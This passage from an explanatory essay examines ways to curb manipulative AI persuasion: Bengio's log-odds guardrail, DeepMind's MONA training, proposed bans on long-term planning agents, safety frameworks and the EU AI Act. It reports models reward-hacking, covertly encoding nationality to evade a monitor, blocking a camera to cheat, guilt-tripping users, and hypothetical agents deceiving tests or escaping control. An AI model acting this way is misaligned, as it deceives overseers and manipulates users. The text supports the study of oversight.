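ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀))

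The program withholds the answer if the difference in log-odds reaches a set threshold. A rise from 1% to 3% is a difference of 1.12, while a rise from 30% to 32% is a difference of 0.09, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the first answer and allow the second.

Small effects can still add up. Ten messages that each add 0.4 would all stay under this threshold, but together they could raise the probability of harm from 1% to about 36%. A companion program that influenced someone slightly every evening might have this kind of cumulative effect. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit for the whole period of use. The check on single answers doesn't guarantee that an ideal predictor with this guardrail would stay within that limit, so they have to assume it would.

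Bengio's reply is convincing about hidden goals but much less so about persuasion. The gym's engineers chose their assistant's goal, so it was never hidden from them. The guardrail would protect the member only if someone had listed manipulation as a harm and the gym couldn't remove the guardrail. The 2026 paper's guarantees don't cover deliberate misuse, and the 2025 proposal says that preventing misuse also requires laws and treaties.

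Cost is another obstacle. According to Wiblin's summary, Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, has raised about $35 million, while building a model on the scale of the leading ones would cost billions. Critics fear that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter.

### Rewarding only the next step

An easier approach keeps the goal but limits how strongly the system pursues it. Developers already penalise language models for moving away from the original model during reinforcement learning, and Cicero's planner used a similar penalty to stay close to human play. The penalty reduces performance somewhat, and it preserves honesty only to the extent that the original model was honest. A small departure from the original model can also do a lot of harm, as with the gym's false claim about back pain.

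Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind expect such penalties to stop working as systems learn strategies that people don't understand. They propose *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA). Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with its own reward and all later rewards, while MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an approval score from an overseer, who predicts how useful the step will be without seeing what it leads to.

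Suppose the gym's assistant can open by asking why the member joined or what she dislikes about her body. Her answer to the second question would make a guilt trip two messages later more effective. Neither question brings an immediate reward. An overseer scores the two questions as follows.

| Opening question | Approval | Later rewards | Ordinary total | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why she joined | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
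| What she dislikes about her body | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Ordinary training favours the question about her body, even though the overseer disapproves of it. MONA favours the other question because it never counts later rewards toward the opening. The overseer doesn't need to detect the scheme. The assistant can still learn multi-step plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

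Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three tasks. In the first, a small Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that bad code could pass. With MONA, it earned less reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

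In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but described the same finances as worrying when the researchers changed her nationality to English. Changing the nationality made this model's decisions much less accurate but hardly affected the MONA model, which scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

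The third task was a grid game in which a program had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box falling in. Programs that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box so they could score with both, while the MONA program pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers made the approval scores less accurate, the MONA program had to look further ahead to finish the task, but at some planning distances it still finished without cheating.

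The source of the approval matters. In another version of the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the result in place of the overseer's judgement. The hidden signals came back because the model learned to write summaries that influenced the copy. The reward after each turn in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* has a similar weakness, since it depends on how a simulated listener reacts. An overseer for the gym would have to judge whether a message is reasonable rather than whether it works.

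### What short-sighted training leaves out

None of the three tasks involved persuading anyone. Much of the dishonesty researchers have measured in persuaders also doesn't require a long scheme. In a single message, the Old Bailey prosecutor could invent a confession, or the travel chatbot could falsely claim to have booked a trip. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA doesn't prevent a single bad step that earns a high reward, such as telling users what they want to hear. Penalties for false claims address those cases more directly.

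MONA also leaves the system with an incentive to mislead the overseer, and an overseer who works for the gym may approve of guilt trips.

MONA could greatly reduce the performance of systems that find strategies people don't understand. In a game against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think better monitoring is enough.

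Rewarding the assistant for keeping members for years gives it an incentive to be honest, which short-sighted training also weakens. Under MONA, the overseer would have to account for any future loss of trust. But long-term rewards also encourage schemes that members never discover, so which kind of training is better depends on how often members discover the schemes.

### Forbidding the most capable planners

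In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable *long-term planning agents*, systems that choose plans by how well they expect each one to serve a goal over a long period. They also propose strict government control of the resources needed to build these agents, and mandatory reporting.

They favour a ban over testing because they think tests are unlikely to reveal the danger. An agent that could gain by deceiving people would have a reason to behave well whenever it recognised a test. A test that gave it a real opportunity to escape human control would be more informative, but also dangerous.

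The ban's main drawback is that we would lose the useful work such agents could do. It would also be hard to introduce, because companies and countries compete to build them. When someone asked Bengio, who co-wrote the proposal, how to convince the leading companies not to develop agents, he answered that nobody could and that regulation was the only option.

For persuasion, a larger problem is that the ban targets much more powerful systems. GDP-Zero searched only a few turns ahead, and picking the best of twelve drafts requires no long-term planning. Controls on large computing resources wouldn't stop a gym from adding either method to an existing model. The proposal makes more sense for a future system that could influence millions of people over several years and hide its purpose from its developers.

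### Thresholds and bans on manipulation

Developers can also measure how manipulative a model is and add safeguards when it passes a threshold. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the capabilities that call for stronger protection. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm likely to result.

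In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

A company can use a capability threshold to identify a risk before anyone misuses a model, but persuasion is hard to reduce to one number. Most of the effect in the 2026 experiments had faded about ten months later, so a company that tested only the immediate effect could reach a very different conclusion from one that tested months later. Neither test would show whether the model had used manipulation or good arguments. Restrictions on use don't require the company to measure persuasion, but they depend on it noticing what its customers are doing.

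Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to harmful effect. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Distorting people's decisions can be the system's objective or only its effect, so the ban could cover a gym's AI assistant that lies to members even if nobody at the gym intended it to. But an invented cancellation fee that costs a member one month's payment probably isn't significant harm.

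A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, helps providers of general-purpose models comply with the Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and lists harmful manipulation among the risks providers must assess.

### Search added after release

A model can pass a test and later become more persuasive without further training. If a regulator had set a limit of 8 points, the smaller Llama model in the 2025 British experiment would have passed on its own (about 6 points) but failed with the selection program attached (about 9).

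The EU ban covers this case because it applies to the whole system and to those who use it, so the gym would be responsible for a planner it added. The duties for general-purpose models fall mainly on the company that provides the model. Under the code of practice, that company should test the model with tools similar to those that users and realistic attackers would have, which could include a search program. The company still has to guess which search program to use, and GDP-Zero's planner and a scoring model trained on real conversations might give very different results.

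Rules based on training computation are more likely to miss the addition of search. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and search done while answering does not count toward that total. *Position* (2025) makes this objection to computation-based rules in general and proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take on their own. That would work better for programs that move money or copy themselves than for programs that persuade people, which may do nothing but send polite messages.

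A company that runs a model on its own computers can look for signs of search, such as a customer requesting twelve replies to the same message. But a programmer comparing several solutions produces the same pattern, so the company would also have to check what the replies were for. If the company has released the model's parameters, a customer can run the whole search on their own machines, where the company can't see it. Bengio pointed out in his 2025 talk that anyone with the parameters can also delete safety conditions from the code or train the model to ignore its safety training.
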